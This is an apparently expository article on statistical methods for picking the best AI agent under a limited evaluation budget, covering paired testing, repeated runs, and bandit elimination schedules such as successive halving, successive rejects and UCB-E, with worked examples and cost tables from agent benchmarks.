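# Adaptive query selection for choosing the best AI agent under a fixed evaluation budget

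## Choosing one agent with a limited number of test runs

Adaptive query selection is a way of comparing AI agents when testing all of them on everything would cost too much. An agent here is a complete system, consisting of a language model, its tools, its settings and its scaffold (the program around the model that gives it access to tools, stores its memory and controls when it retries). A company that wants an agent to fix bugs may have a dozen candidates, a few hundred old bugs to test them on, and money for perhaps a tenth of the possible trials. It uses the results so far to choose which agent to test on which bug next, and at the end it picks one agent. The theory comes mostly from best-arm identification, the statistical problem of finding the option with the highest mean from noisy samples. The name comes from slot machines, with each agent treated as an "arm" and each test as a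 pull.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, set the problem out for language models and prompts, and the same notation works for agents. There are m agents and n queries. A query is one test task, and a run is one agent attempting one query once. The results fill a table, the score matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each query. The entry Sᵢⱼ is the score of agent i on query j, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean score of agent i is the average of its row:

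μᵢ = (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ) / n

The best agent has the largest μ, and the gap Δᵢ is the difference between that μ and agent i's. The table starts empty. The evaluation budget allows T runs, where T is much smaller than m × n.

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) treats the pool of n queries as the whole target, so an evaluator who fills in a row knows μᵢ exactly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the queries as a random draw from a larger, unseen population, so even a full row gives only an estimate. The company with the old bugs cares about next year's bugs, so Miller's treatment applies to it.

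Two common measures of the final choice are error probability, the chance that the chosen agent is not the best one, and simple regret, the difference between the best agent's mean score and the chosen agent's. A method can do poorly on one and well on the other, even on the same data. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tests selection methods by replay, a simulation in which a method requests results from a complete, previously recorded table, so its choice can be checked against the true best agent. On 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, one method with a quarter of the full budget picked the highest-scoring agent within the buyer's price limit only 60.5% of the time, but its average regret was just 1.4 percentage points.

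An evaluator can fix either the number of runs or the acceptable chance of error. In the fixed-budget version, the evaluator has T runs and tries to minimize the chance of choosing the wrong agent. In the fixed-confidence version, the evaluator sets an acceptable chance of error, say 5%, and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible. Two nearly equal agents can make a fixed-confidence evaluation last a very long time, whereas a fixed-budget evaluation still ends with a choice after T runs.

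### What it costs to fill the whole table

The best public record of these costs is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents through the same testing software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000. That averages less than two dollars a run, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. Evaluating one model cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate live websites. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website has since grown to 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models.

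In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) breaks down HAL's evaluation costs by benchmark. Running one agent on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web search and reasoning, had a median cost of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 before any discount for cached text. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a single task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. The medians for seven HAL benchmarks add up to roughly $790 per agent, so testing ten candidates would cost about $8,000, in most cases for only one attempt per task. Srinivasan and Menzies used token logs and standard prices to calculate the cost of running each of 34 agents on each of 48 SWE-bench tasks. The total was $5,399.89, or about $3.31 per agent-task pair.

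These dollar figures go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from September 2025 and note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen by 80% since its release. Whatever the prices, the number of candidates multiplies. Scaffolds change both score and cost, so each pairing of a model with a scaffold is a separate candidate, and five models with three scaffolds at two levels of reasoning effort make thirty candidates. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a separate $22,000 sweep across agent configurations in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold.

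### Two decisions and two scarce resources

For each run, an adaptive evaluator uses an allocation rule to choose the agent and a query-selection rule to choose the query. A method may adapt only one of these choices to earlier results. The first algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, a bandit algorithm, picks the agent based on the results so far, then draws a query at random from those the agent has not yet tried. Their second algorithm also chooses the query adaptively, giving the agent the one whose result is hardest to predict from the rest of the table.

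Zhou and colleagues separate inference, in which the system produces an output, from scoring, in which a person or program grades it. Inference uses up runs and scoring uses up labels, and either can be in short supply. When automatic tests grade a coding agent's patches, almost all of the cost comes from the runs. For an agent that drafts legal memos, a run might cost a dollar and a lawyer's opinion of it a few hundred.

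This distinction determines whether a reported saving helps a given evaluator. Suppose ten agents have each answered 500 queries, and a method uses the 5,000 outputs to select the 100 queries on which the agents differ most, so that only those are graded. This reduces grading by 80% but saves no runs, because the method needs every output to find the disagreements. It would help the legal evaluator considerably but not the coding evaluator.

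### Telling two close agents apart

Take two agents that would solve 62% and 58% of all queries of some kind. How many queries does it take to show that the first is better? The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. That means at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equal agents, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required number is

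n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (variance of the difference on one query) / (gap)²

where the two constants come from the normal distribution and their sum squared is 7.85.

Suppose first that each agent gets its own random set of queries. A single success-or-failure result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The samples are independent, so the variances add to 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.479. The squared gap is 0.04² = 0.0016, so n = 7.85 × 0.479 / 0.0016, or about 2,350 queries for each agent and 4,700 runs in all.

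Now suppose both agents run on the same queries. They both solve 55% of them and both fail 35%, the first agent alone solves 7%, and the second alone solves 3%, so the totals are still 62% and 58%. The 10% of queries that only one agent solves are called discordant. The difference in score on each query is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. With the same gap and standard of proof, the same formula now gives about 480 shared queries, or 960 runs, which is almost five times fewer than before.

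The saving arises because both agents tend to fail on hard queries and succeed on easy ones, so the effect of query difficulty largely cancels when one agent's score on the shared queries is subtracted from the other's. If the two agents' successes were independent, about 48% of shared queries would be discordant, and the formula would give 2,350 again.

A fivefold reduction is larger than usual, though. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two calculations on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. Sharing the queries cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. At the median factor, the pair at 62% and 58% would need about 1,100 shared queries. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula already allows for shared queries.) The paper also shows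 that multiplying the per-agent figure from a standard calculator by one minus the correlation can give half the right number. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this method gives 515 with three of the five tools examined, while the correct answer is 1,028.

All these formulas assume that the queries are independent. Ten issues from the same code repository give less information than ten issues from ten repositories. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

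The number of queries needed to rule out an agent is inversely proportional to the square of its gap from the leader. An agent at 42% is five times as far behind the leader as an agent at 58%, so ruling it out takes 1/25 as many queries, or about 94 per agent instead of 2,350, even with separate samples. An evaluator who gives every candidate the same number of runs therefore collects far more evidence than necessary about the weak agents and too little about those close to the leader.

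Choosing the better agent is also much easier than proving that it is better. An evaluator with a fixed budget doesn't need a statistically significant result, and the sensible choice is whichever agent is ahead when the budget runs out. With the 7% and 3% rates above, the better agent is ahead after 50 shared queries about 81% of the time, if ties are broken at random. After about 170 shared queries, the probability of choosing the wrong agent falls to 5%. After 480, the number that gives 80% power, the wrong agent is ahead well under 1% of the time. The significance test is therefore a demanding standard that suits someone who has to defend the result to others, while a buyer who only wants a good agent can stop much earlier.

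### Only the discordant queries show who is ahead

Suppose two agents run on the same n queries, where b is the number that only the first agent solves and c is the number that only the second solves. The difference between their average scores is (b − c)/n. Queries that both solve or both fail don't change b − c, so they don't affect which agent is ahead, but they count in n and so affect the size of the gap.

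McNemar's test, the standard test for paired successes and failures, uses only the discordant queries, those on which exactly one agent succeeds. If the two agents are equally good, each discordant query is equally likely to favor either one, so b, the number that one agent wins, behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 queries. The new method wins on 8, the old one wins on 1, and they agree on 11. Nine tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 1 or more unevenly with probability 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, about 0.039, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Adding 180 queries on which the methods agree would shrink the measured gap from 35 percentage points to 3.5 but leave the probability at 0.039.

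Query selection can reduce the number of runs because only discordant queries help show which agent is better. In the example with 10% discordance, about 48 of the 480 shared queries are discordant. An evaluator who could identify those 48 in advance would need 96 runs instead of 960. But nobody knows whether a query is discordant until both agents have run it, so every query-selection rule has to guess where the agents will disagree, using past results, other agents or the queries themselves. A real rule can therefore only approach the tenfold saving in this example. Running only the discordant queries would also greatly exaggerate the gap between the agents, giving scores of 70% and 30% when the true scores are 62% and 58%.

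On n queries, an exact McNemar test can only separate two agents at the 5% level if the observed gap between them is at least 6/n. Srinivasan and Menzies take the most favourable case, in which every disagreement goes the same way. With d discordant queries, the two-sided probability is then 2 × (1/2)ᵈ. This is 0.0625 for d = 5, which fails the 5% test, and 0.031 for d = 6, which passes.

The stronger agent needs more wins if the weaker one wins any queries. It needs 8 wins against one loss, 10 against two, and 12 against three. The table lists the minimum requirement alongside the costs that Ndzomga collected.

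| Benchmark | Queries | Median cost per agent | Highest cost per agent | Smallest resolvable gap, 6/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 | 13.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 12.0 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | 12.0 points |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 | 9.2 points |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 3.6 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 2.0 points |
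| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 | 2.0 points |

None of these benchmarks has the 480 queries that the four-point example requires, and on four of the seven a four-point gap could not pass the test even if every disagreement favoured the same agent. The floor also understates the gap needed in practice. When Srinivasan and Menzies simulated tests with the amount of disagreement that real agents show, a gap had to reach 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 13.3 points on GAIA before the test detected it 80% of the time. Many neighbouring places on agent leaderboards therefore remain statistically unresolved.

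For a given pool, the smallest difference an evaluator can detect depends on how often the two agents disagree as well as on the number of queries, n. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the smallest gap that a test detects 80% of the time as 2.80 × √(d / n), where d is the share of queries that only one of the two agents gets right. In its example, two methods disagree on 35 of 200 questions, so this gap is 8.3 points. For two versions of one agent that disagree on only 5% of the same questions, it would be 4.4 points.

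All of this depends on the two agents running the same queries. An allocation rule that gives each agent its own random queries, as the first algorithm of Zhou and colleagues does, loses some of the advantage of pairing but can send runs where they seem most useful. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how close the leading agents are and how much they agree.

### A new query or another run of an old one

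So far each cell of the table has held one fixed result. But real agents are random, so the same agent may succeed on a query in one run and fail on it in the next. An evaluator can therefore use another run to try a new query or repeat an old one.

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, and the split applies equally to the difference between two agents. Let V be the variance from one query to the next in the agents' true difference, meaning the difference that would remain after endless repeats. Let W be the variance from one run to the next on the same query. If both agents run k queries r times each, the variance of the estimated gap is

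(V + W/r) / k

Repeats shrink only the second term, while new queries shrink both. Now fix the number of runs per agent at R = k × r and substitute k = R/r. The variance becomes

(r × V + W) / R

The first term grows with r and nothing gets smaller, so r = 1 is best for as long as there are unused queries.

Miller's example for a single agent assumes true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 200 runs, the standard error is 3.5 points for 200 queries tried once, 4.1 for 100 queries tried twice, and 5.0 for 50 queries tried four times. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A plan that repeated every call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times as error-prone as one that divided the same budget between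 questions, prompt wordings and repeats according to how much variance each contributed.

The loss from repeating a query instead of running a new one depends on the ratio of V to W, and V can be small for close rivals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance for a very large number of pairs of language models and found that the run-to-run part is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the query-to-query standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run one. At exactly half, running every query twice instead of running twice as many queries once raises the variance by 20%. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of standard errors was about one sixth, which reduces the increase to about 3%. A new query is still better than a repeat, but only slightly better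 when comparing two variants of one agent.

Repeats become necessary when the queries run out. Once k reaches n, only the W/r term can be reduced further. In Miller's example with 198 queries, increasing the runs per query from one to ten reduced the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Running 1,980 different queries once each would have reduced it to about 4.2, but only 198 were available. Agent benchmarks are small, so an evaluator comparing a few leading candidates can run out of queries quickly.

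Agents' scores also vary considerably between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run of the benchmark was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. According to their power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so 9 runs require 4,500 attempts per agent. These estimates account only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks.

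An agent's score on a single query can vary drastically between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-report task and 0.10 on another. This variation makes discordant queries less reliable evidence that two agents differ in ability. Suppose an agent always solves or always fails 80% of queries and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20%. Two runs of that agent will disagree on 10% of the queries, the same share as in the worked example above, even though ability is identical. A rule that selects for disagreement will favor such queries, and one run per agent isn't enough to identify which disagreements would recur in a second run.

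If repeats are necessary, the number can vary by query. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a pilot round on every query, then further runs in proportion to each query's estimated standard deviation, a scheme survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. The aim is to spend the most runs on queries that an agent solves about half the time and no further runs on those it always solves. A small pilot can make these estimates wrong. An agent that solves a query 90% of the time will give the same result twice in a row with probability 0.82, and after a two-run pilot that query would get no further runs.

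Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness between runs, since that changes the system under test and can turn run-to-run variance, which repeated runs would average out, into query-to-query variance, which they can't. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) kept the randomness but gave the models under comparison the same random numbers, so that differences in the random draws didn't favor any model. On MMLU, with several Llama models, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 40%. The method requires control over the sampling step and models that share a vocabulary, and an evaluator who rents agents from different companies will rarely have either.

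Repeated runs also help an evaluator estimate how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 results. If an agent always gets the same result on a given task, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't know this without repeats. Their design uses 1,100 runs to attempt every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and it sets the width of the confidence interval from how often the first and second attempts disagree. In replays of language-model results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The 220 second attempts are worth making when the decision to stop early,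 or to pay more for the higher-scoring agent, depends on the interval's width, but they are of little use to an evaluator who will simply choose the leader when the budget runs out.

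## Dropping weak agents in rounds

The simplest allocation rule divides T runs equally among m agents, so each agent attempts T/m randomly drawn queries, and the evaluator picks the one with the highest average score. No rule does better for two agents, according to *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010). With three or more, the standard algorithms move runs from the agents that are clearly behind to those in front, and differ mainly in how they do it.

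For example, an evaluator might be choosing among eight coding agents. One solves 62% of all queries, another solves 58%, and the other six solve 45% each. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and, for now, tests each agent on its own randomly drawn queries.

### Two measures of difficulty

Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of the whole field by adding up 1/Δ², the term that governs how many runs it takes to rule out one agent, over all the agents:

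H1 = 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + … + 1/Δₘ²

The best agent has no gap, so its term uses its distance from the second-best agent, though some later papers leave that term out. In the example, the top two agents each contribute 1/0.04² = 625, and the six weak agents each contribute 1/0.17², or about 35, so H1 is about 1,458. As a rough guide, an adaptive rule needs on the order of H1 runs to find the best agent with reasonable probability.

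The second measure, H2, is the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎², where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the agent ranked i-th from the best. Here H2 is 2 × 625 = 1,250, which comes from the rival in second place. The agent in last place gives only 8 × 34.6, or about 277. H1 is always at least H2 and at most log(2m) times H2, or about 2.8 times H2 for eight agents.

Uniform allocation gives every agent as many runs as it takes to separate the closest pair, so the figure to compare with H1 is m/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, or 8 × 625 = 5,000. This is 3.4 times H1, which roughly indicates how much an adaptive rule could save here. If all seven rivals solved 58%, H1 would also be 5,000, and adapting would save little.

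### UCB-E

UCB-E, short for "upper confidence bound exploration", decides after every run which agent goes next. It gives each agent an index,

index = average score so far + √(a / R)

where R is the number of runs the agent has had and a is a number that the evaluator sets in advance. The agent with the highest index gets the next run. An agent can have a high index because it has done well or because it has had few runs. When the budget is gone, the evaluator ignores the index and picks the agent with the highest average. This is the bandit algorithm that Zhou and colleagues used for language models.

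Everything depends on a. Audibert and colleagues prove their best bound for

a = (25/36) × (T − m) / H1

which comes to about 1.14 in the example with 2,400 runs. Suppose the 62% agent is unlucky and solves only 3 of its first 10 queries. Its index is 0.30 + √(1.14/10), or about 0.64. A weak agent averaging 45% drops below that index after 33 runs, and the rival averaging 58% drops below it after about 340. So the true leader gets its next run after roughly 550 runs in total, with plenty of budget left to recover.

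If the parameter a were ten times smaller, the unlucky leader's index would be 0.41. The rival's index can't fall below its own average, which stays near 0.58, so the leader would never run again and the evaluator would choose the wrong agent. A larger budget wouldn't help. Audibert and colleagues construct a case in which the best agent succeeds three times in four, every rival always scores one half, and the error probability is at least 4 to the power −(4a + 1) whatever the budget. If a is too large, the bonus outweighs the averages and UCB-E becomes uniform allocation.

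The right value of *a* depends on H1, which depends on the gaps that the evaluation is meant to measure. Estimating H1 during the evaluation is risky. An overestimate makes *a* too small, which can stop the best agent from getting more runs after unlucky early results, and an underestimate spends too many runs on weak agents. Audibert and colleagues tried this approach in a variant called Adaptive UCB-E, which updates its estimate at fixed points. In simulations with 4 to 30 arms, it beat every fixed-schedule rule they tested, including on a problem they had designed to make it fail. They had no proof that it would keep doing so, and they doubted that a general proof exists.

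### Successive halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced successive halving, also called sequential halving, which needs no such parameter. The number of rounds is log₂ m, rounded up, and each round gets an equal share of the budget. In each round, the remaining agents get the same number of runs, and the better half go through to the next.

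With 8 agents and 240 runs there are three rounds of 80 runs:

| Round | Agents | Runs per agent in this round | Total runs per agent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

The two finalists get 70 runs each, compared with 30 under uniform allocation. The four agents dropped after the first round get only 10 each. The method needs at least m × log₂ m runs, or 24 here, because every agent must run at least once in the first round.

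With only ten runs per agent, successive halving can permanently eliminate the best agent in the first round. The 62% agent solves five or fewer of its ten queries about 32% of the time. If it solves exactly five, it has about a one-in-three chance of finishing in the bottom half, and if it solves four, the chance is nearly 80%. Over all possible scores, with ties broken at random, successive halving eliminates the best agent in the first round about 19% of the time.

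Another weakness of the original algorithm is that it ranks the agents in each round on that round's runs alone, as Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016) point out in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. The final choice in the example therefore uses 40 runs per agent and leaves out the other 30. If the 62% and 58% agents are the last two, the better one is chosen about 64% of the time on 40 runs each and about 69% on all 70. Uniform allocation would give each agent 30 runs, and the better one would then be ahead 62% of the time.

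Over all three rounds, a normal approximation gives the original algorithm roughly a 55% chance of choosing the 62% agent, compared with roughly 52% for uniform allocation. The advantage is small because, with 240 runs, successive halving loses in the first round most of what it gains in the final.

Halving suits agents that take a long time to run, because all 80 runs in a round can happen at the same time. UCB-E in its basic form must wait for each result before choosing the next agent. An evaluator with only 20 machines has to split the rounds into batches, and one batch can then include the last runs of one round and the first runs of the next, before all the results are in. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, handle this by completing one agent's runs before starting another's, so that agents with complete results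 can advance first. They prove that this method picks the same agent as ordinary halving if there are at least four batches per round and enough runs to give every agent one in each round. Under this condition, the evaluator in the example could use 12 batches of 20 runs and still pick the same agent.

### Successive rejects

Successive rejects, from the same paper as UCB-E, drops one agent at a time. It has m − 1 rounds, and at the end of each round the agent with the lowest average over all its runs so far leaves. When s agents remain, each of them runs until its total reaches

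R(s) = (T − m) / (L × s), rounded up

where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For eight agents L is 2.218. With 240 runs, the first agent leaves after 14 runs, the next after 15, and the others after 18, 21, 27 and 35. The two finalists have 53 runs each, and the total is 236.

Compared with halving, this schedule gives the weakest agents more runs and the finalists fewer. It also drops the best agent in the first round only if that agent has the lowest average of all eight, whereas halving drops it if its average is in the bottom half.

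H2 comes from the proof of the algorithm's error bound. When s agents remain, at least one has a true rank of s or worse, so its gap is at least Δ₍ₛ₎. The leader can come last only if it scores no higher than that agent. After R runs each, the chance that an agent with gap Δ matches or beats the leader is at most exp(−RΔ²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. The number of runs per agent, R(s), is proportional to 1/s, so the exponent R(s) × Δ₍ₛ₎² is smallest in the round where s/Δ₍ₛ₎² is largest. H2 is that largest value, and the algorithm is most likely to lose the leader in that round.

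### The error bounds

The table gives the error bounds for all four rules. Shahrampour and colleagues restate the halving bound from Karnin and colleagues, and the table uses their version. The constant c in the first row is unspecified.

| Rule | Must know in advance | Bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | nothing about the agents | of the form exp(−c × T × Δ² / m), with Δ the smallest gap |
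| UCB-E | H1, to set a | 2Tm × exp(−(T − m) / (18 × H1)) |
| Successive rejects | T and m | m(m − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − m) / (L × H2)) |
| Successive halving | T and m | 3 log₂ m × exp(−T / (8 × H2 × log₂ m)) |

In every row the error falls exponentially as the budget grows, but the bounds are far too loose to plan a budget with. To guarantee a 5% error probability in the eight-agent example, the bounds require about 17,600 runs for successive rejects, 156,000 for successive halving and 495,000 for UCB-E. A direct calculation with the normal distribution suggests that successive rejects would reach 5% with about 3,600 runs. The differences between the three bounds mostly reflect differences in the proofs, so they are no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

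The exponents show more about how the budget must grow with the number of agents. UCB-E's exponent contains H1 and no logarithm of m, but only if the evaluator already knows H1. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proves that a rule without good advance knowledge of the difficulty must lose a factor of order log m in the exponent on some problems. Successive rejects loses no more than this, so no rule without that knowledge can improve on its worst-case exponent by more than a constant factor.

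Both elimination rules require knowing the budget T at the start, because the schedule depends on it. An evaluator who receives more money after dropping four agents can give the remaining agents extra runs but can't undo the early eliminations, which would have been based on more runs under the larger budget.

### When to make the cuts

Even a constant-factor improvement can save a lot of money. In *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, Khair and Komiyama (2026) keep the rule of dropping the lowest agent and change only the timing of the cuts. Their schedule sets R(s) in proportion to 2s/(s − 1)² instead of 1/s, so it uses fewer runs before the early cuts and more on the last few agents. They derive it by making the error bound equally strong in every round, because the round with the weakest bound determines the guarantee.

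Their theory covers normally distributed scores with equal variance. It measures how fast the error shrinks in the worst case as the budget grows, after adjusting for H1. The new schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best rate possible for any adaptive rule, while the original schedule's share falls slowly towards one quarter as the number of agents grows. For eight agents, by their formulas, the original schedule achieves at least 64% of the best possible rate, and the new schedule is 1.45 times as fast as the original. For thirty agents, the new schedule is about 1.85 times as fast, still well short of four times.

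With 2,400 runs, the six weak agents in the example almost never affect the outcome, so the error probability is close to the chance that the 58% agent beats the 62% agent in the final. It can then be calculated directly:

| Rule | Runs per agent before the first cut | Runs per finalist | Chance of choosing the wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | no cuts | 300 | 16% |
| Successive halving, last round only | 100 | 700, of which 400 count | 12% |
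| Successive rejects | 135 | 540 | 9% |
| Successive halving, all runs | 100 | 700 | 6% |
| Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 64 | 784 | 5% |

In this example, ignoring results from earlier rounds doubles the error of successive halving. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping those results.

This field has a single close rival, which favors schedules that leave more runs for the final rounds. Shahrampour and colleagues had already shown that the best schedule depends on the field. They replaced s in the original formula with s to the power p. A p above 1 leaves more runs for the final rounds and suits a field with one or two close rivals, while a p below 1 is better when all the rivals are about equally far behind. The evaluator has to choose p without knowing which kind of field they have.

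Khair and Komiyama's simulations show how much a wrong guess can raise the error rate. They compared the two schedules on twelve problems with 31 to 80 arms, with 10,000 repetitions of each. The new schedule had a clearly lower error rate on nine, including a problem based on film ratings, where the error fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. Two comparisons were inconclusive. On the remaining problem, the new schedule gave each arm 27 runs before the first cut instead of 53, and the error rose from 5.0% to 15.9%. None of the twelve problems used results from language models or agents. When runs are few and the evaluator has no idea how the candidates are spread, the original schedule is the safer choice.

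The size of the query pool can matter more than the schedule. These calculations assume that an agent can always draw a fresh query, but SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so the finalists in the 240-run example would run out of new ones 20 runs before the end. The evaluator could repeat old queries or give the leftover runs to agents that would otherwise be dropped early. With a small pool, the second option is attractive because it lowers the risk of dropping the best agent in the first round, where that risk is highest.

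### Giving the survivors the same queries

So far each agent has run on its own random queries, which gives up the advantage of comparing agents on shared ones. Dropping agents in rounds makes it easy to share queries, because the survivors of any round have all had the same number of runs. The evaluator can shuffle the pool once and run every surviving agent on the queries in that order. UCB-E gives agents different numbers of runs, so an agent with 40 runs and one with 300 can share at most 40 queries.

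Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, add paired comparisons to successive rejects by testing all the surviving models on the same questions. Their algorithm, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), has no parameters to tune.

The shared list cancels the effect of query difficulty only to the extent that the same queries are difficult for the agents being compared. It could even make the comparison worse for two specialists that each solve what the other can't, since they would disagree on more queries than by chance. That seems to be rare among language models, since sharing helped with all 40 of Kotawala's pairs.

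Applying Kotawala's median factor of 2.15 to the 2,400-run example gives the following error probabilities:

| | Separate queries | Shared queries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 16% | 7% |
| Successive rejects | 9% | 2.5% |

Sharing the queries reduces the error slightly more than dropping the weak agents does and uses no extra budget, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who does only one. The two work well together because dropping agents gives the finalists more runs, and sharing makes each of those runs more informative.

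A mathematical guarantee has to account for the similarity explicitly. The bound exp(−RΔ²) in the proof for successive rejects assumes independent samples and uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. The difference between two agents on a shared query can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to it gives the weaker bound exp(−RΔ²/2). A bound based on the variance v of that difference does reflect the similarity. Under a normal approximation, it is exp(−RΔ²/(2v)). For the 62% and 58% agents on separate queries, v is 0.479 and the bound is about exp(−1.04RΔ²), almost the same as in the original proof. If they share queries and disagree on only 10% of them, v is 0.098 and the bound is about exp(−5.1RΔ²). The guarantee that Lyu and colleagues prove for SySRs also gets stronger as the models become more similar. They note that earlier attempts to exploit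 similarity between models had mixed success.

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* tests SySRs on 15 standard benchmarks for language models. Of all the methods compared, SySRs had the lowest average error rate and needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably in the worst case. According to the paper's lay summary, the method can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three. These results are for language models answering questions. Two versions of one coding agent probably fail on many of the same tasks, which should favor SySRs, but agents also vary more from run to run, and sharing queries does not cancel that variation.

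The shared list needs to be in random order. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 37 human evaluations of machine translation, averaging 15 systems and 570 items each. The systems in each replay went through the items in the same order. The researchers scored each method by how well its ranking matched the full results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and mistakes near the top of the ranking count most. With a random order, successive rejects scored 0.949 and uniform allocation 0.924, averaged over a range of budgets. With the easiest items first, successive rejects fell to 0.749 and uniform allocation to 0.873.

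The score for successive rejects fell more because the systems it dropped early had faced only easy items, so their averages were too high compared with the survivors'. Estimating each item's difficulty and correcting for it brought the score back up to 0.912. This problem matters less to an evaluator who only wants a winner, since the survivors of each round have all faced the same items. But easy items that nearly every system handles well are still little help in identifying the best one. The organizers of the 2026 WMT translation competition have since used adaptive allocation in a live human evaluation.

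Very large fields may call for a different method. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) introduces GittinsEval, which starts from a prior estimate of how well a typical candidate will score, and compares it with SySRs and UCB-E. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 1,500 candidates per subject (15 models with 100 prompt templates each) and a budget of 10% of the full table, the stronger version of GittinsEval had substantially lower simple regret than either of the other methods, especially early on. Its advantage was smaller on two benchmarks with 122 and 103 candidates.

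The comparison somewhat favors GittinsEval, because that version took its prior from the average scores in the same tables it was tested on. Still, the number of candidates probably explains much of the result. For a subject with 100 questions, the budget is 15,000 runs, or ten per candidate, and the original successive-rejects formula would make its first cut after two runs per candidate. Many of the 1,500 candidates are also the same model with slightly different prompts. An evaluator with so many similar candidates would do better to test a few prompts per model first, and then eliminate in rounds only among the ten or twenty candidates that remain.

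## Concentrating runs on the closest rivals, and the limits of any rule

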